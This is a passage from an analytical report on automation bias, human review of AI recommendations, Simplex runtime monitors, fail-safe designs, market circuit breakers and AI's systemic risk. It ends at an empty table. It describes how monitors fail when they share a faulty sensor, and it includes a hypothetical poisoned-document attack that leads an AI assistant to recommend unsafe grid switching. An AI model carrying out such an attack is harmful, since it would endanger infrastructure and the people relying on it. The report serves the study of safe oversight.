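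Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill can all lead to the same mistake. Suppose a model passes a scan as healthy although it shows a tumour. A complacent radiologist approves the result without looking closely. A radiologist with automation bias sees a suspicious shadow but decides that the model must be right. A radiologist who has lost skill looks carefully but no longer recognises the shadow. More time to review each scan might help the complacent radiologist, but would do little for the one who has lost skill.

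A radiologist might also reasonably approve the result because the model is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. People who cannot tell the difference do best to follow the model if it is right more often than they are, and their own judgement otherwise.

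Suppose a model and an operator each make the same 2,000 yes-or-no decisions. The model is wrong in 5% of them and the operator in 15%, independently. They disagree in 370 cases, and the model is right in 285 of those. An operator who always follows the model makes 85 errors that they would have avoided alone, and each may look like automation bias afterwards. The 285 errors that the model prevented are much harder to notice because they never happened.

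An operator who overrides the model only occasionally can do better than either would alone, but only if the model makes enough errors. For example, an operator who corrects half of the model's errors but also overrides 2% of its correct outputs would lower an error rate of 5% to 4.4%, but raise one of 1% to 2.5%. The same condition applies to a critic in a chain of language models.

These counts treat all errors as equally harmful. If acting on a wrong output does 100 times as much harm as delaying a correct one, the operator should stop and check whenever the chance of an error is above about 1%. An operator may therefore be right to trust a model that is 95% accurate when it sorts post, but not when it selects missile targets.

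### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
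|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) included a group that made decisions about tutoring without AI. On questions where the AI was wrong, this group made fewer mistakes than people who saw its suggestions. When participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation, professional tutors followed wrong answers 66% of the time, and people without tutor training did so 76% of the time.

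Experience offered some protection in both studies. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar pattern for ear infections. Its measure of automation bias fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience. Values above 1 mean that the AI misled people. Today's experienced doctors presumably learned mostly without AI. If models take over routine cases, the next generation may have less of this protection, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

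Results for wrong advice alone can make a helpful tool look harmful. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If these figures held, an AI that was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by about 11.6 points overall. Students lost 9.6 points from wrong feedback but would still gain overall from such an AI.

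### Advice under time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people accept more of a model's errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people comparing faces with help from a simulated recognition system relied on it more under time pressure. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 31% under low time pressure, 45% under medium and 44% under high. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

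More time does not always make people more sceptical of an AI's advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites earlier research in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, but tended to defer more often to wrong advice.

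Time pressure may also give people more reason to rely on a model when they are least able to check it. *The PERFORM Study* gave junior doctors and language models the same questions in obstetrics and gynaecology. Without a time limit, the doctors answered 73.2% correctly and the models 76.9%. With a limit, the doctors' score fell to 49.6% and the models' to 67.5%, so the models' lead grew from about 4 points to 18. The doctors did not see the models' answers, so the study did not measure automation bias.

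### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content.

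People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but people with the AI reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while those who are bad at it override good advice and accept bad advice.

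Companies usually automate a control decision because the model makes it better than a person does, so adding a human check may lower average performance. The check can still be worthwhile if it prevents a few very harmful errors. Most of these experiments measured average accuracy, so they provide little evidence about such rare cases.

### The Maven system and the strike on Minab

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, to plan strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combines radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data, and proposes which units and weapons to use. It can also suggest targets. Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model in Maven. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes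 it as summarising documents, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer if teams worked in parallel. For example, 100 teams working around the clock would have had 2.4 hours per target. Much of the review could also have taken place before the war, because the military had compiled lists of fixed targets over decades. Still, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials told Bloomberg the pace left less time for additional confirmation.

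One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children, and Torpey at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a figure of 182.

The error began in a database that listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the military's targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

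Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date, sources told CNN (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

Torpey, citing Bloomberg, reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also relied too heavily on Maven. They expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. If this is true, they made an error of omission. They took the lack of a flag to mean that the records were sound, much as FirstEnergy's operators trusted their frozen alarms in 2003.

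Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one.

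Earlier reports attributed the strike to people rather than AI. In March, Albergotti's sources said human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. This and the later account could both be true, since people can make an error and then fail to catch it partly because they trust a machine. Both accounts rely mostly on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that a learned model made the error.

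The evidence for automation bias in the strict sense is also thin. Commanders who ignore a warning to save time may be accepting a risk, and staff who expect a check that does not exist have misunderstood their tool. Staffing also mattered. Torpey reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site before the strike.

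Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish systems that a person can interrupt from systems that need a person's approval to act. US commanders had to approve strikes, so this system had the stronger form of oversight. But their approval could not correct errors in the database unless somebody checked its information against another source.

An officer from outside Central Command submitted the official report in April 2026, according to Cohen. Lawmakers demanded its release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published it by 26 November. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was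 a military target.

### Approvals as evidence

How often operators approve a model's recommendations depends on their vigilance as well as the model's accuracy, so an organisation that judges the model by its approval rate might be misled. The table shows a model that makes 10,000 recommendations a year, of which 300 are wrong. For simplicity, operators in this example reject only wrong recommendations.

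| Share of errors that operators catch | Approval rate | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97.6% | 60 |
| 50% | 98.5% | 150 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 270 |

As operators become less watchful, they approve more of the model's recommendations, so the approval rate rises even though the results get worse. Managers who trust that rate may then give operators less time to review each recommendation, which makes them catch even fewer errors. If engineers treat approved recommendations as correct when they retrain the model, it will also learn to repeat the errors that operators missed.

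Checking a random sample of approvals against independent evidence would show whether operators catch most errors or only a few. In a sample of 300 approvals, reviewers would find about two errors if operators had caught 80% of all errors, and about eight if they had caught 10%. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, not that a machine decides instead of a person.

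A count of approved targets that missiles hit would include the school in Minab as a success. The US military normally reviews all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike. Cohen reports that the first two stages of this review indicated within a week that the United States was responsible, but that nobody had ordered the third and most thorough stage by early July. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the investigators' findings to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

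## Fallbacks, limits and circuit breakers

Operators may miss a model's errors because they have too little time or trust the model too much, so engineers can also build protection into the system itself. Each of the common devices changes one of the quantities that determine whether an error dies out or spreads.

| Device | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Lowers gain | A cap on each correction keeps an overreacting cruise control from swinging ever more widely |
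| Buffer | Adds time | An 8 kWh battery runs a 2 kW phone mast for 4 hours after a power cut |
| Segmentation | Lowers the branching ratio | Halving the number of parts each failure can reach cuts the ratio from 0.95 to 0.475, and the average cascade from 20 failures to 1.9 |
| Diversity | Lowers common-cause error | A monitor with its own sensor can notice an obstacle that the main sensor misses |
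| Staged release | Limits how many systems receive a fault | An update that first goes to 1% of 3,000 cars can affect only 30 of them before engineers stop it |

All of these safeguards have drawbacks. Suppose a fixed rule limits each correction to 5 metres in the cruise control that corrects by 2.5 times the error. A gap error of 12 metres then becomes 7, 2, −3, 2 and −3 metres over the next five cycles, so the car still swings but, from the second correction on, stays within 3 metres of its target. The same limit slows down a good controller, which would need three cycles instead of one to remove a 12-metre error.

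Segmentation can reduce the spare capacity available to absorb a failure. At 79% load, the five power lines from the earlier example can survive the loss of one. If engineers split them into a group of two and a group of three, losing one line of the pair puts 158% load on the other. The failure can't spread to the group of three, but the pair fails after a loss that the joined grid would have survived.

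Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly. If a fault shows up once in every 1,000 car-days of driving, a one-day trial with 30 cars has only a 3% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 100 days, and even then the trial might not include a blackout or flood that triggers another fault in every car.

### The Simplex design

Engineers cannot anticipate every situation a learned controller will meet, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes adding runtime protection. It builds on the Simplex design, which pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler, verified one.

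*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and a simple check confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. A control loop often has no way to check whether a command is the right one, but it is enough to check that the machine could still recover after carrying it out.

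Each cycle has four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could keep the machine safe from that state onwards.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

The third step is stricter than asking whether the machine is safe now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not crashed, but no controller can save it. For a car approaching a wall, the state is recoverable if

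distance to the wall > vτ + v²/(2b)

Here v is the car's speed, b is its maximum braking deceleration, and τ is the longest time before the brakes take effect, including the wait for the monitor's next check. At 20 metres per second, with τ = 0.5 seconds and b = 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect and another 40 before it stops, so the backup must take over at least 50 metres from the wall.

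The guarantee can fail if these numbers are wrong. If the road is wet and the brakes work half as well, the car needs 90 metres to stop. A monitor that still switches at 50 metres lets the car hit the wall at 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h, even though the monitor and the backup both worked as designed. Engineers need to know the weakest braking, the longest delay, the largest measurement error and how obstacles can move. They can assume the worst case for all of them, but then the backup will often brake when it doesn't need to.

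Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, loosen the limits on a mobile robot's learned controller by choosing among several backup controllers according to the conditions. The learned controller must stay within the states from which a backup can certainly recover, so a better backup gives it more freedom. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller was trained by behaviour cloning. The monitor can work without information about why such a controller drifts, provided it can identify the point at which the drift would become irreversible.

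The backup can itself be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proposes checking the backup's plans during operation instead of verifying the backup beforehand. If the backup does not produce a safe new plan, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. The check still depends on an accurate model of the machine's motion.

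Designers also have to decide when the main controller may take over again. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design. Their version returns control to the learned controller and retrains it after it has proposed an unsafe action. Returning control too early can make the system switch back and forth between the two controllers, which may wear out equipment.

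### Simplex in aircraft

Sha describes the Boeing 777 as a practical example of the principle. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its second controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the second one can handle.

An automated fallback can also take over from a human controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a tight turn and the aircraft dived, losing more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

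Its designers ranked preventing collisions as their third requirement, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order helped pilots accept the system. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers did not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, which leaves almost no time for a person to step in if the system fails.

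### A monitor that relies on the same faulty sensor

Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor or the backup fails in one in a million of those cases. The aircraft is then in danger about once in a billion hours, roughly the standard for the worst failures in commercial aviation. But if one in 100 dangerous commands comes from a sensor error that also misleads the monitor, the rate rises to once in 100,000 hours, and improving the backup controller cannot lower it.

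*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier Simplex designs did not handle gross perception failures. If a car's perception network misses a truck and the monitor uses the same network, the monitor misses it too and never switches to the fallback. The paper lists four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the one in Tempe. In each, the car's system failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it.

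Their design adds a separate check that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A conventional geometric algorithm only checks whether something is in the way, so classifying the object as a bicycle or a pedestrian cannot delay it. Engineers can also work out which obstacles it is certain to detect. For example, if it detects anything taller than 10 centimetres plus 1 centimetre per metre of distance, it will detect a half-metre obstacle from 40 metres away. With the braking figures from the wall example, the car could then safely travel at up to 64 km/h.

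The team tested the algorithm on real sensor data and the whole design in simulation. The design assumes that no data are late or lost. A broken lidar could still mislead both systems if the learned network also uses it.

### Ways to fail

A protective device also needs a rule for its own failures. The F-16 system does not act if something it depends on has failed, because a false reading could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This leaves the pilot unprotected but keeps the device from doing harm.

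Engineers distinguish several such rules. The table shows how each applies when a program that scores website visits cannot read its latest data file.

| Rule | What happens | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | The program shuts down | Everyone, if the website cannot work without it |
| Fail-closed | The program blocks every visit it cannot score | Human visitors |
| Fail-open | The program lets every visit through | Website owners, who get more bots |
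| Keep the last good configuration | The program goes on using the previous file | Website owners, if new kinds of bot appear |

In November 2025, the new version of Cloudflare's proxy crashed when it loaded a faulty file. Cloudflare has since changed how its critical products fail (Cloudflare, 2026). They now keep the last good configuration where possible and otherwise fail open or closed, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none. The bot-detection program would now reject an unreadable file and use the old one, or fail open if the old one were missing too.

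This order suits a service whose customers mainly want their websites to stay up. Failing open would be a poor rule for a login check, since an attacker could get in by crashing it. Keeping old data also works badly for measurements that change quickly. If a car on cruise control is closing on the car ahead at 2 metres per second and keeps using its last distance reading, that reading will be wrong by 20 metres after ten seconds.

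Cloudflare also changed how it releases configuration files. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the first outage, another faulty change disrupted 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. Both changes had reached the whole network within seconds. The company already released software in stages, starting with its own employees, but it didn't do this for configuration changes. A tool called Snapstone now releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the results and reverses a change automatically if something goes wrong.

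For some services, the company also runs separate copies for different groups of customers. Updates to Workers, which runs customers' own programs, go first to free customers, who therefore bear more of the risk. The staged process ran more than 50 times for Workers in one week.

Cloudflare expects the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because the file crashed the proxy as soon as it loaded, and a health check can easily detect a crash. A file that made the bot scores slightly worse would be harder to detect. Staged release also delays urgent fixes, and the December change was meant to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability.

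Security controls had kept some engineers from reaching the tools they needed during the outages. Cloudflare created backup access for 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

### Safe for one vehicle, harmful for a fleet

A car can stop as a simple fallback, while a fixed-wing aircraft in flight has to keep moving, for example by circling. But engineers who judge a stop by its effect on one car don't account for other cars that may stop at the same time.

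Suppose an ambulance has to travel 20 blocks along a street with two lanes in its direction, and it can pass a block unless stopped cars occupy both lanes. If each lane on each block has a 1% chance of containing a stopped car, independently of the others, the ambulance gets through 99.8% of the time. If a shared trigger raises that chance to 20%, the ambulance gets through only 44% of the time, even though every car follows the same rule as before.

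The stopped robotaxis in San Francisco created this kind of problem, as did the trading firms that all paused during the Flash Crash. A fleet needs a limit on how many vehicles may stop in the road, or a second fallback such as pulling over to the kerb. Enforcing a limit requires a central system that counts the stopped cars, and its communications may fail in the same emergency that stops them.

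### Trading halts

Market-wide circuit breakers deliberately halt trading across a whole stock market. The financial industry adopted them in 1988, after the main US share index of the time fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. They halted trading only once before 2020, in October 1997, according to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they halted it four times, for 15 minutes each.

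A halt gives people time to gather information and decide what to do, but traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. MIT Sloan describes a mathematical model in which prices become much more volatile as the market approaches the threshold. Investors in the model know that a halt would leave them stuck with their shares whatever the news, so they have a reason to act early.

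The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to accelerate towards the 7% threshold. This fits the magnet effect, but bad news can also speed up a fall, and halts happen only on days when prices fall far. On three of the four days with halts, the market then stayed near 7% down for most of the day, and on the fourth it later fell almost twice as far.

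*Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a study by the exchanges' own industry federation, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to sell, and that trading costs fell and prices stabilised afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. The studies may differ because they used different periods and comparisons, and four halts in one month are too few to establish whether halts calm markets.

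The design of a halt probably matters too. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, after a series of sharp market falls (Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week*, 2020). A 5% fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. When trading resumed after a pause, a further drop of only two percentage points would stop traders from selling until the next trading day. The market closed early twice in the first week, and regulators suspended the system.

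### What official guidance asks of operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies applies several of these ideas to AI in operational technology. It asks operators of critical infrastructure to:

- set thresholds at which a system stops using AI, and make sure it can return to conventional automation or manual control
- limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop
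- keep the power to switch off AI features that suppliers build into their products
- train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors, or against what they can see and hear themselves
- add failures of the AI to their emergency plans.

The agencies also warn that AI can couple actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure. They advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to choose their own thresholds. It reports no tests of how well the recommended fallbacks work.

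Some of the advice is hard to follow in fast loops. The agencies note that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. When that happens, having a person in the loop does little to help. Manual control works as a fallback only while staff still know how to run the plant by hand.

A year later, *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. It points out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI helps run power grids and communications but also needs electricity, water and data links. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to intervene. The paper urges governments and companies to act before AI is so deeply embedded that it is hard to change course, but its recommendations are also non-binding.

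The protective measures differ widely in their legal force and in how well experience supports them.

| Measure | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide trading halts | Binding on all US stock exchanges | Four halts in 2020, with mixed results |
| Automatic ground-collision recovery in the F-16 | Built in, but pilots can switch it off | Real use, including the 2016 rescue |
| Simplex for learned controllers | Mostly a design choice, with an industry standard for drones | Mainly simulations and fault-injection tests |
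| Cloudflare's staged configuration releases | Company policy | Routine use |
| Return from AI to conventional or manual control | Voluntary guidance | None in the guidance |

An operator could test the last of these by switching off the AI for an hour on a quiet day and checking that the plant still runs.

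## The argument that machine learning raises systemic risk, premise by premise

Warnings that machine learning will make large systems more fragile usually rest on four premises:

1. Learned models fail in unfamiliar conditions.
2. Integrating them into control loops tightens coupling and adds common-cause errors.
3. The resulting errors grow or spread instead of dying out.
4. Operators cannot catch the errors in time.

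If all four premises hold for the same system, a model error there can become a large failure. A good case for each premise separately is not enough, because if each held for 80% of systems, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41%. In practice they probably hold together more often, because a fast, tightly coupled loop leaves little time for a safeguard or a person to act.

The conclusion that risk rises is also a comparison, so it holds only if learned models do worse in these respects than the people or rules they replace.

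### Learned models fail in unfamiliar conditions

The racing kart that fell off its track and the robot arm that never started moving both failed in situations their training data did not cover. Waymo's robotaxis have had similar trouble on public roads. In November 2026, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

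California had barred Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways a few days earlier. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said three of the cars had driven into restricted construction zones on separate occasions. Another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the closed lanes.

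The cars' behaviour alone does not show that a learned model was at fault. A car that drives past a row of cones may have failed to recognise them, or it may have recognised them and followed a badly written rule.

Such faults can also be hard to correct. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said every car had the new software. The correction may still have helped, because the count of incidents does not account for how far the cars drove before and after that date.

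The premise that learned models fail in unfamiliar conditions is true, but people and hand-written rules fail in them too. The Mars Polar Lander shut off its engines because of a rule that worked as written, and human drivers also pass stopped school buses. The premise alone therefore does not distinguish learned models from what they replace.

### Crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers

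Driverless cars can be compared unusually directly with human drivers, because they do the same job on the same streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, supported the work.

The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial contacts until 2025, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless technology and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles with no human driver and were involved in 64 of these crashes.

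| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Crashes with nonfatal injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.08 | 0.54 | −85% |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | +19% |

The last row includes only three Waymo crashes, so the true rate for cyclists could be well above or well below that of human drivers. The study leaves out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate, and has no rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was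 small.

The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers. They are the right baseline for deciding whether robotaxis make streets safer, though a sober, attentive driver would do better than average.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. By its count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of about 58). Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but they rest on public crash reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

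In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had spared at least 841 people from injury. To get this figure, Waymo raised the injury crash rate for human drivers, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the figure would be about 510, and the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The baseline may matter even more in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its largest reduction in any city, but the IIHS study found a smaller reduction there than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to reflect the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study used a much larger area that includes Oakland. The two analyses also count different kinds of crashes over different years, so the baseline may explain only part of the disagreement.

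*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Doyeon Jang, 2026) covered every operator by comparing types of crash, which requires no mileage data. This method can show which crashes driverless cars tend to have, but not whether they crash more or less often. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two were equally common.

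Jang also gives a reason to discount the injury figures. About half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. In Jang's sample, 28% of the driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

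These comparisons are good evidence that a system with learned models can meet unfamiliar situations and still crash less than human drivers do. They don't isolate the models' contribution, because replacing human drivers also removes drunk driving and phone use at the wheel.

### What a lower accident rate cannot show

None of these comparisons counts the stops during the San Francisco blackout against Waymo, because stopping, even in front of an ambulance, is not a crash. Crash rates mostly reflect separate accidents rather than rare events in which many parts fail together.

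Even single fatal crashes are too rare to compare Waymo's cars clearly with human drivers. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of the same record. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles to establish a difference.

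Disasters are even rarer. If a city's robotaxis share a flaw that has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster in any year, the chance of *n* years without a disaster is 0.98ⁿ.

| Years without a disaster | Chance of this record despite the flaw |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 149 | 4.9% |

To rule out, with 95% confidence, a flaw that causes a disaster once every fifty years on average, the city would need 149 years without one. The record generally has to be about three times as long as the average interval between disasters. A short record is weak evidence. Someone who initially gave the flaw a 50% chance of existing should still give it 45% after ten years without a disaster.

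Watching more cities helps only with some kinds of failure. Watching 100 cities for 18 months would yield 150 years of combined experience, which would be useful evidence about local triggers such as blackouts. But if a faulty update could stop the cars in all 100 cities within the same hour, the cities count as a single system for that risk. The software also changes over the years, so a large part of any long record would cover versions no longer in use.

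Someone who cares only about expected deaths should probably still welcome robotaxis, even if they could cause a rare disaster. Suppose human drivers in a region cause 100 deaths a year and robotaxis would cause 20. Over 50 years, robotaxis would save 4,000 lives in ordinary traffic, so a one-in-fifty-year disaster would have to kill more than 4,000 people to outweigh that benefit. But the 80% reduction in ordinary deaths provides almost no information about how likely the disaster is or how many people it would kill.

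### Integration tightens coupling and adds common causes

The record is not enough to establish how likely such disasters are, so any estimate depends heavily on theory. Perrow's theory of normal accidents gives perhaps the strongest reason to expect them. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it as a book in 1984.

The theory applies even when the parts are sound and the staff are careful. Large accidents usually begin with small failures that would be harmless separately but combine in a way nobody foresaw. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts, so engineers cannot test them all. Going from 10 parts to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 and the number of groups of three from 120 to 1,140. If the system is also tightly coupled, the damage spreads before anyone understands what is happening.

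Perrow also argued that the remedies for complexity and tight coupling conflict. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, because no rulebook covers every combination of failures, but a tightly coupled system needs strict central procedures, because there is no time to improvise. An organisation running a system with both properties cannot fully meet both needs. He concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, and that society should redesign or give up those that could cause a catastrophe.

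Learned models seem to fit this theory well. They rarely have a specification, so engineers find it harder to foresee how they will interact with other parts. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid company uses an AI assistant from an outside supplier. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant uses, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine. An employee under time pressure accepts it. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other automated tools reuse the same false information. All four premises hold in this illustration.

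Whether a learned model tightens coupling depends on how engineers install it. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which limits a model's permissions, isolates it from other systems and provides a way to undo its actions. A model can also loosen coupling, as the cars on Interstate 24 did when they left larger gaps to damp traffic waves.

The other half of the premise, common-cause error, has better evidence, since language models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes. But the people and rules that models replace also fail together. Lenders misjudged the same risks before the 2008 financial crisis, programmers working separately forgot the same special cases, and alcohol impairs many drivers on the same holiday nights. To show that learned models are worse, researchers would have to measure how often models and people fail together at the same task, and nobody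 has done this for most control loops.

Shared software can also make a flaw easier to remove. Waymo can correct thousands of cars with one update, while a city can't quickly retrain all its drivers. But an update could also spread a new fault to just as many cars.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large organisations suffered computer failures during one week in November 2026. Some people took them as a sign of a common cause, and AI was an obvious candidate. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), describes what went wrong.

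| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
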